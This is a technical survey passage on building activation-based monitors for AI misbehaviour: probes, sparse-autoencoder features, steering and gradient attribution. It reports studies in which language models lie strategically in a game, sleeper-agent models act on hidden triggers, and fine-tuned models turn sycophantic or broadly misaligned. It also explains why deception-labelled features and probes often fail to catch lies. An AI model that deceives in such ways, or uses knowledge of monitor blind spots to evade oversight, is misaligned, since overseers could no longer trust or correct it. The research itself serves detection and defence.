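Researchers had a similar disagreement in 2018 about networks that classify images. They had long studied units that respond to only one kind of image, such as the "cat neurons" that DeepMind (2018) described as easier to interpret than other units but no more important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

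$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a network for sorting small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) draws the lesson for neuroscience, which has also concentrated on clearly tuned neurons, that the units most important to a network's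 performance may well be hard to interpret.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class.

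The two results are compatible because they measure importance for different outputs. Damage to a single class is the closer comparison for monitoring, because a monitor usually looks for one rare kind of behavior. A test of a unit's effect on the model's average performance could easily miss a unit that matters only for counterfeiting requests.

Another weakness of removing single units is that other units may carry the same information, a problem familiar from experiments that silence brain areas. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) cite *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), which removed many units cumulatively and suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all. Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity.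 In one network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

These experiments show that a network can learn to do without selective units, but a network that has them may still depend on them. That dependence may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective neurons did more damage early in training than later.

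### Features labelled "deception"

A feature labelled "deception" seems an obvious choice for a monitor meant to detect lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested such features with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. Each model played the leader and received a transcript of five earlier rounds. In the sixth, other players asked directly which side it was on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

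The researchers then examined SAE features in a Gemma model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. One likely reason is that the labels come from texts about deception. A newspaper report on a fraud contains words such as "betrayed" and "misled", but a player who falsely claims to be loyal uses the same words as a loyal player.

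Steering did not work well either. In Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, concealment or identity. Turning down any single deception feature did not stop the lying. Suppressing three features at once occasionally did, but made the text much less coherent. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it could change the output. A monitor only has to detect the lies, so the inactive features are a more serious problem for it than the failure of steering.

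DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ran as few as two trials on some models. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win. A bluff in a game may differ internally from an attempt to deceive a real user, so the same features might be more active in the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

The researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading, and compared each feature's average activation when the model made the trade and when it refused. Plots of the activations showed a clear separation between trades and refusals. In an SAE for a smaller Llama model, the features that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation", which a search for "deception" would not have found. But the wording varied from prompt to prompt, so these features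 may reflect differences between the prompts rather than between the model's decisions.

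## Ranking units by how well they separate cases

Comparing features between trades and refusals, as DeLeeuw and colleagues did, is a way of ranking units by how well they separate cases. A builder can calculate $d'$ or AUROC for every unit on labelled examples and keep the highest-scoring units without knowing what any of them responds to. But this scores each unit in isolation, while a probe combines many units, and the best combination can include some that cannot separate the cases at all on their own.

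### The best weights for two groups

Suppose harmful and harmless requests have different average activations but vary around those averages in the same way. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the list of differences between the averages, one entry per unit. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, a table of each unit's variance and of how strongly each pair of units fluctuates together. If a probe has weights $w$, the average scores of the two groups differ by $w^\top\Delta\mu$, and the scores within each group have variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Therefore

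$$d'^2 = \frac{(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\Sigma w$ must be proportional to $\Delta\mu$. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change $d'$, so the best weights and the separation they achieve are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu, \qquad d'^2 = \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. If the activations in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, no other rule separates the groups better. In that case, as the number of examples grows, logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, approaches the same direction.

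If the units fluctuate independently, each weight is the unit's difference in averages divided by its variance, and the squared $d'$ values simply add up. Scoring units one at a time then gives the right ranking. Correlated units are different. Suppose units A and B both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Unit A averages 1 higher on harmful requests, while unit B has the same average on both kinds. The best weights are

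$$w = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.8\\ -2.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit A has a $d'$ of 1 alone and unit B has a $d'$ of 0, but together they reach 1.67, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. Unit A might respond to real currency but also fluctuate with how much of the request is about money, while unit B tracks only how much is about money. The best guess of A's fluctuation is then 0.8 times B's. Subtracting it keeps the difference of 1 between A's means for the two kinds of case and reduces A's standard deviation from 1 to 0.6.

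If we replace B with a unit C that separates the groups exactly as well as A and has the same correlation of 0.8 with it, the best combination of A and C has a $d'$ of only 1.05, because C mostly repeats what A provides. A builder who picked the two units with the highest individual scores would choose A and C and miss the much better pair, A and B. A safer method is to start with the best unit and repeatedly add whichever one most improves the combination on fresh examples. This doesn't guarantee the best possible set, but here it would find B.

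The extra separation depends on the correlation staying the same. If A and B fluctuated independently in live traffic, the weights above would give a $d'$ of 0.78, which is worse than using A alone, because subtracting B would add noise instead of removing it.

### Why large weights do not identify a concept

Neuroscientists often train classifiers on brain recordings and treat the weights as a map of where the brain carries out some function. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why such maps can mislead in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the heartbeat recovers the signal, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Someone who treated these weights as a map would wrongly conclude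 that the signal was equally present at both sensors.

The same thing can happen over time instead of space. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may put a large weight on brain activity from before the stimulus appeared. That activity can't contain information about the stimulus, but subtracting it as a baseline makes the response clearer. In another example, the sensor without the signal gets twice the weight of the sensor with it.

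Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. They contrast this with an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. For a probe with a single score $s = w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix across all the examples. Each entry measures how much a unit's activation varies with the probe's score. With the best weights, the multiplication by $\Sigma_x$ undoes the multiplication by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the pattern is proportional to $\Delta\mu$. For units A and B it is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only A responds to the concept.

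Even the sign of a weight can be misleading. If B averaged 0.5 higher on harmful requests instead of having equal averages, its weight would still be negative, at −0.8. An engineer inspecting the probe might conclude that B's activity indicates a harmless request, when it actually indicates a harmful one. In the earlier example, the neuron that was a noisy copy of another carried information but had a weight of exactly zero.

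Weights match the pattern only when the units are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is rarely true of brain data. Units with different variances also need rescaling first, because a unit with a small range of activations needs a larger weight to have the same influence. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts classifier weights into patterns before comparing brain regions. It uses only the patterns' size, because correlations between sources and other factors can still affect their sign.

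The weights show which units the alarm needs to read, and the pattern helps describe what the alarm detects. Unit B doesn't respond to counterfeiting, so it would be wrong to call it a "counterfeiting unit" because of its large weight, but removing it would make the alarm worse. Neither the weights nor the pattern shows which units affect the model's reply.

The distinction also applies within a sparse autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the encoder detects features while the decoder generates activations from them. A feature's encoder weights may therefore partly cancel other activity, and its decoder direction is the more natural representation of the feature.

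### Correlated noise in large populations

A layer has thousands of units, but whether a probe can separate two groups by combining many weak ones depends on how their noise is related to the concept. Suppose each unit has a $d'$ of 0.3, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. The table shows the $d'$ of the best combination.

| Number of units | Independent noise | Shared noise, concept raises every unit | Shared noise, concept raises half and lowers half |
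|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.94 | 10.0 |

The shared noise makes all the units rise and fall together. If the concept also raises all of them, the probe can't distinguish the concept from the noise, and the combined $d'$ never exceeds 0.95. If the concept raises half the units and lowers the others, subtracting one half from the other cancels the shared noise, so the correlation helps slightly.

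Real noise is more complicated, but the principle is the same: noise limits a large population if it changes the activations in the same proportions as the concept does. Write $d_0'$ for the separation without that noise, and $\varepsilon$ for the noise's variance, measured with the gap between the two groups as the unit of length. Then

$$d'^2 = \frac{d_0'^2}{1 + \varepsilon d_0'^2},$$

which stays below $1/\varepsilon$ however large $d_0'$ becomes. For example, requests might vary in how realistic the banknotes should look, and this might affect every unit in the same way as the difference between stage money and real currency. If the standard deviation of this variation is half the gap between the groups, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and $d'$ cannot exceed 2, or an AUROC of about 0.92. Adding units from the same layer would not help.

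A more ordinary problem is estimating $\Sigma$. For 4,000 units, it contains about 8 million different variances and covariances, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand labelled requests. Builders therefore usually penalise large weights during training. As the penalty increases, the probe's direction turns from $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ towards $\Delta\mu$, the difference of means. Using $\Delta\mu$ doesn't cancel correlated noise, but it requires much less data and cannot depend on a correlation that later disappears.

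### Information that a probe can read and the model may not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the then-common assumption that a model uses any property a simple probe can read from its activations. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, removed the direction it found, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

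Removing directions can do damage whatever information they contain, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

| Property removed | Accuracy of the probe | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
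| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect fairly accurately whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing each one worsened predictions, though that figure is very imprecise with so few properties. The phrase result is more convincing because it shows directly that information can be readable without contributing to a particular output.

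The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in the tests in the table. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have finished using this information before it reaches the last layer.

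### Steering along directions that read well

The distinction between filters and patterns may explain why a good probe direction can be poor for steering. Adding the difference of means to the activations changes them as the concept does, while adding the probe's weights also changes units that the probe uses only to cancel noise. In the example of units A and B, adding the weights would raise A and lower B, although the two normally rise and fall together and the concept doesn't affect B. This would also help explain why the detection and steering directions found in Llama are nearly perpendicular, since correlations among thousands of units can make the direction of $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ very different from that of $\Delta\mu$.

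In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and high stakes (conversations that could have serious real-world consequences). For each, they trained a logistic regression and calculated a difference of means, with several ways of combining tokens. They then tested detection and steering on new kinds of examples.

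To measure steering, they altered the model's activations as it read a transcript that lacked the behavior, then asked it whether the behavior was present. A shift of 0 means its answer did not change, and a shift of 1 means it changed by as much as its answers usually differ between transcripts with and without the behavior. The table shows the best result for each behavior, with steering at twice the average distance between the two groups.

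| Behavior and test examples | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression | 0.71 | Difference of means | 0.35 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression | 0.77 | Difference of means | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means | 0.88 | Logistic regression | 0.77 |

Deception and high stakes show the expected split, but sycophancy shows the reverse. This may be because of how the probes combined tokens. The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last words, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference. The best detector used only the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio never tested its direction for steering. The difference of means they used for steering was averaged over all the tokens, while the logistic regression that steered best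 had learned which tokens to emphasise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that logistic regression is inherently better for steering sycophancy.

The split for deception is also less clear than the table suggests. On a second set of 54 examples, the difference of means was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.99. In those examples, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the instructions before them differed. Logistic regression's advantage came from the role-play examples, where the replies differed.

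Changing the model's judgment of a transcript often didn't change what it wrote. When the steered model continued the high-stakes conversations, another language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly its replies showed the behavior. The average rose only from 1.7 to 2.4, although the same steering had shifted the model's judgment by more than the full gap. For sycophancy, moderate steering with the difference of means raised this rating from about 1 to 9.4 while moving the model's judgment the wrong way. The steering also made the text much less coherent. Each average covers only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgments, but whether a direction appears to work clearly depends on which output is measured.

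Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied how reading and steering develop during training. Xun tested six models from Pythia, an open family with published training snapshots, at eight points in training on four kinds of task. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Linear probes could read the correct answer with an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000, the earliest point tested. The models' own answers developed much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

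Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and measured whether the model favored the correct answer more strongly. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were negative, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 comparisons would cross the threshold by chance, so none of the five deserves much weight on its own.

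The overall null result is stronger, but it concerns a narrow intervention. Xun added a direction of length 1 at one place in the network. By the end of training, the largest model's normal activity along that direction was about 2.2, so the standard push was less than half that size. Xun reports that other strengths did not help either. Random pushes in the largest model typically changed the answer score by 0.033, twice the largest effect Xun measured anywhere, so small real effects would be hard to detect. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

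The probes' very early success may also be due more to the tasks than to the models. The tasks were controlled contrasts in answer format, and a barely trained network can preserve enough of its input for a probe to detect them. A monitor could use that information, but a high AUROC would not mean that the model had learned to use it.

Roy and colleagues tried to correct false trivia answers by steering and failed. The difference between filters and patterns cannot explain this failure, because they used logistic regression only for detection and steered with a difference of means. They tried steering at both the layer where the probe worked best and the last layer, but only at one token position, just before the reply began.

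In five of the seven models, a simpler measure, the probability that the model assigned to its own words, detected false answers better than the best probe did. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.75 for this measure and 0.67 for the probe. Unlike this measure, the probe could raise an alarm before the model had written anything, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.63. A builder should therefore compare the best-separating units with such simple measures before deciding that activations are worth monitoring.

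### What failed steering does not prove

Failed steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the intervention may have come too late. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, probes for high stakes worked best at layer 20, but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. By layer 20, the model may already have used the information and passed its conclusion elsewhere. Xun intervened at the layer where the probe worked best, and Roy and colleagues intervened either there or at the last layer, so both could have missed an earlier layer where the same information mattered.

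Removing a direction, like silencing a brain area, is an imperfect test because the information may be stored elsewhere. Successful steering, like electrical stimulation, shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that it normally does. Barez and colleagues note that steering may also change several features at once.

A direction that separates cases well can still make a good alarm. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the resulting activations. This direction identified the triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to calculate it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful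 behavior. The researchers attribute this to a gap between triggered and ordinary inputs that was large enough to show up along many directions. The gap may be unusually large because developers deliberately trained the behavior into these models, so the result doesn't show that such a simple direction would detect harmful behavior that arose without such training.

### SAE features or dense activations?

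A builder also has to decide whether a probe should read a layer's original activations, which researchers call dense because most of them are nonzero, or the activations of SAE features. A little algebra suggests that the choice should often make little difference. The SAE reconstructs the dense activations as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$, so the score of any dense probe is

$$w^\top x = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top w)^\top a + w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + w^\top(x - \hat{x}).$$

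A probe that reads every SAE feature can therefore match any dense probe except for the last term, which depends on what the SAE failed to reconstruct. It can also do better, because the encoder sets weak activations to zero, which a linear probe on dense activations cannot do. But it has many more weights to learn. A monitor that reads only a few features has fewer weights but loses the information in the others.

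Studies published in 2025 seemed to disagree about whether SAE features or dense activations work better for classification. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, traces part of the disagreement to unequal comparisons. Gallifant and colleagues reported good classification with SAE features and tried several ways of combining them across tokens, but their dense baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also let a dense probe learn how to combine tokens, which reduced the apparent advantage of SAE features. The survey also notes that the studies differed in other ways, including their choice of features and classifiers, so the treatment of tokens may not explain the whole disagreement.

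Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a more direct comparison. They trained probes to detect lies using dense activations and 131,072 SAE features from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. The training examples covered fabrication, omission and exaggeration, but the test lies came from other situations. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

| Kind of lie tested | Dense activations | SAE features |
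|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is a human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows a user's secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers given under harmful pressure | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Dense activations did as well or slightly better each time, but neither kind of probe would make a useful monitor. On the last test, both tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on examples from each test situation, using activations from after a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.92, again with little difference between dense and SAE versions. Some of the improvement may come from the follow-up question, but the activations clearly contained information that the original probes did not detect. Better training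 examples would probably help this monitor more than replacing dense activations with SAE features.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), standard SAEs fail to generalise to combinations of concepts absent from the training data, although SAE features could in principle help with these. An example is concepts 1 and 3 appearing together when training included only 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. Linear probes can also fail on such combinations when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, because the concepts' directions then overlap. The paper recommends calculating a new sparse representation for each input instead of using a fixed encoder, which would add computation to a monitor.

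Selecting SAE features with labelled examples has produced better results for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well each feature in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, based on the share of tokens that activated it. They excluded features with very low output scores on Arad and colleagues' measure and kept the best predictors from the rest. On the AxBench steering test, these features did almost as well as a reference fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. Ranking by separation can therefore help to find features that affect the output, but the output-score filter makes it hard to tell how much of the success came from separation alone.

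For an alarm, a dense linear probe is the better starting point, because it is simpler and SAE features showed no consistent benefit in the direct comparison. SAE features are more useful for investigating why an alarm went off. However, the features with the largest weights may serve only to cancel noise, so the investigator should check how each one responds to harmful and harmless requests.

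## Ranking units by how much they change the output

Only an intervention can show that a unit affects the output, but a model has far too many units to test one at a time. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes work at OpenAI that typically uses SAEs with 2 million features. Ablating each feature separately would mean running the model 2 million times for a single prompt. Steering takes even more work, because the model has to write new text for each feature and a person or another model has to judge it. Researchers therefore start with gradient-based estimates and ablate or steer only a shortlist.

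### From a gradient to an attribution

A gradient measures how quickly an output would change if each activation in a layer rose slightly. Software can calculate it for the whole layer in one backward pass, which works from the network's output back to its input. The output has to be a single number, and the OpenAI researchers use the log-loss $L$ of a completion, the text the model writes after a prompt. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the completion's probability, so it rises as the completion becomes less likely.

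Let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ at one token, and let $d$ be a feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Their dot product, $g \cdot d$, is the slope of the loss along that direction. A strongly negative slope means a little more of the feature would make the completion much more likely. Ranking features by this slope takes the least compute of any method, but it doesn't account for whether the features are active.

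Attribution takes activity into account at almost no extra cost. It estimates the effect of mean ablation, which sets a feature to its average. Write $a$ for the layer's activations at the token and $\bar a$ for their average over a wide range of prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing simplify by ignoring the SAE's encoder and measuring the feature's activity as $a \cdot d$. Mean ablation replaces this with $\bar a \cdot d$ and changes the loss by

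$$\Delta L = L(a\cdot d \leftarrow \bar a\cdot d) - L(a\cdot d).$$

If the result is positive, removing the feature makes the completion less likely, so the feature was promoting it. Over a short distance, a function changes by about its slope times the distance moved. Here the slope is $g \cdot d$, and ablation moves the activity by $\bar a\cdot d - a\cdot d$, which equals $-(a-\bar a)\cdot d$. Multiplying the two gives the attribution:

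$$\Delta L \approx -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the feature's activity moves from its actual value to its average. After a single backward pass, the estimate needs only two short multiplications per feature per token.

Suppose a model refuses to help with counterfeiting, and its builders want to know which of three features led to the refusal. The numbers in this example are invented.

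| Feature | Activity above its mean | Gradient of the refusal's log-loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "money" | 8 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| B: "asks for instructions" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: "explosives" | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Ranking by activation puts A first, but its gradient is so small that removing it would have little effect. Ranking by gradient puts C first, although the request has nothing to do with explosives. C is already at its average, so mean ablation would leave it unchanged. Attribution puts B first. Removing B would increase the log-loss by 0.5, which would multiply the refusal's probability by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, compared with about 0.92 for removing A.

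Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that attribution finds the features that caused a completion, whereas a gradient finds features that could cause one. The gradient is therefore better for choosing which features to use to steer towards a completion, at least for small pushes. A small push along C, for example, would do four times as much to produce a refusal as an equal push along B. They suggest calculating attribution on completions the model itself wrote, because the aim is to find what caused them.

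A feature's attribution changes with the prompt. If the next request is about bombs, C might be 3 above its mean and have an attribution of 6. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that the features with the highest overall attribution are usually inactive in any one sentence. A fair comparison of ranking methods on a single sentence should therefore include only the features active in that sentence, because otherwise a method can do well just by identifying which features are active.

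Activity can matter even when the goal is steering. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compared the two kinds of ranking in an image model. Features chosen by gradient alone gave a larger response to weak steering, but the response levelled off sooner as steering became stronger.

### Two case studies at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to find features responsible for bad behavior in language models. Earlier work at OpenAI had compared a model before and after the training that caused the problem, selected the features whose activations had changed most, and tested those by steering. This method can miss the most important features, because a large change in activation does not necessarily affect the behavior. It also requires two closely related models.

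Their alternative uses pairs of completions that one model wrote for the same prompt, one showing the bad behavior and one not. They calculated each feature's attribution for both completions, averaged over the prompt tokens, and ranked features by the difference. Because both completions follow the same prompt, a feature's activations on the prompt are identical for the two, so any difference in attribution must come from the gradients. A monitor reading only the prompt therefore could not use the feature to predict which of the two completions the model would write.

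In the first case study, OpenAI had trained a model to give inaccurate health information, and it then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. Many had decoder directions close to those of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

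For comparison, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between each misbehaving model and a separate well-behaved one. They then steered with every feature in both sets, suppressing it in the misbehaving model to test whether this reduced the behavior and amplifying it in the well-behaved model to test whether this produced the behavior. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behavior than of those chosen by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

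The result supports ranking by attribution, but the attribution ranking compared good and bad completions from one model, while the activation ranking compared two models. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the paired completions, which isolate the behavior better than a comparison between models does. On the other hand, steering is a demanding test for attribution, because attribution estimates the effect of removing a feature at its normal strength.

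The same feature ranked first by attribution difference in both case studies. It was also the most effective feature in either set at producing the bad behavior, increasing general misbehavior by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. Its top-activating examples were long arguments about policy and government, so the usual naming method would probably have labeled it something like "political argument", and someone searching labels for misbehavior would have had little reason to choose it. But steering with it made the model write aggressive, inflammatory text, and the words it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

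### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

A probe's most heavily weighted features might be a reasonable shortlist, even though its weights do not show which units affect the reply. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the model factual statements, allowed it to reply only "True" or "False", and instructed it to answer wrongly. Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

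They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE both by how closely each feature's decoder direction aligned with the probe and by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were still not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

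The researchers avoided logistic regression because its most important features depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. They compared the top 30 features under a strong penalty with the top 30 under no penalty, and only 7% of the features in either list appeared in both, although the probe's training accuracy was at least 98% each time. They instead used a probe without such a setting, so that there would be a single answer to which features it relied on.

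They then subtracted sets of features from the model's activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped about 1%. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with features high in both rankings flipping 12.2% of answers and those high only for the probe flipping 8.5%.

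A further comparison used 16 features in every set and averaged the results over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing most to the probe's score, given their activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

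Ablating the features with the highest gradients changed the output surprisingly little, even though the gradient was the only ranking based entirely on the model's answer. This may be because a feature can have a high gradient while inactive, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. Tiwari and colleagues did not test attribution, which multiplies gradient by activity, so their result is evidence only against ranking by gradient alone.

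The most effective set consisted of the features that accounted for most of the probe's score on these statements, taking both alignment and activity into account. It was chosen without any information about what affected the answer. This probably worked because the probe's direction affected the answer, since removing it flipped 18.1% of answers. A builder who has shown that a direction affects the answer can therefore look for the features that account for most of the activity along it, rather than those best aligned with it, which may hardly be active.

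In one test, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features seems to have taken away evidence for "True" whether or not "True" was correct, so the flips don't show that the researchers found features for lying. The effect reached 31% when they removed 96 shared features but fell to 10% when they removed 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. The gradient ranking had used absolute values, which hide the direction of each feature's influence, so a builder should keep the sign when combining features.

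This evidence comes from one model, one layer and one SAE, and steering may give different results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, but it reports that features similar to the probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. The two findings are compatible if some of those features are usually inactive, since steering can activate a feature that ablation would leave unchanged.

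### Why more observations may not settle the question

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no number of examples of a feature's activations and the model's outputs can reveal what the feature does. Suppose two units have the same activation on every prompt, and the output always equals that activation. The output might depend only on the first unit, only on the second, or on both. The observations would be the same in all three cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the cases, even though steering the first unit would have a different effect in each.

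The difficulty arises whenever an edit moves activations in a direction along which they never varied in the data. Guo and colleagues divided their prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length, and the groups they evaluated had at most 11 prompts each. Eleven points can vary along at most ten directions, while a layer has thousands, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions the data covered. Larger groups would cover more directions, but the problem disappears only if the data cover the direction of the edit or something else is known about the network. A researcher with access to the model can more simply calculate the gradient.

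They also work out why a probe's prediction about an edit can differ from attribution. For this purpose the probe is a straight line fitted to the outputs. Let $\rho$ be the change that it predicts and $\alpha$ the attribution, defined here as the first-order effect of a specified edit on the output. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e,$$

where each term on the right corresponds to a different mistake.

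The term $s$, called the Stein residual, appears when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose an activation is always −1 or 1 and the output is its cube. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The probe therefore predicts only a third of the first-order effect of a small change in the activation.

The omitted-variable term $c$ accounts for units that change together in the data but not under the edit. If two units are always equal in the data and only the second affects the output, a probe that reads the first has a slope of 1, but steering the first does nothing. In practice, the second unit may be the same feature at another token. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, even if those activations determine the answer.

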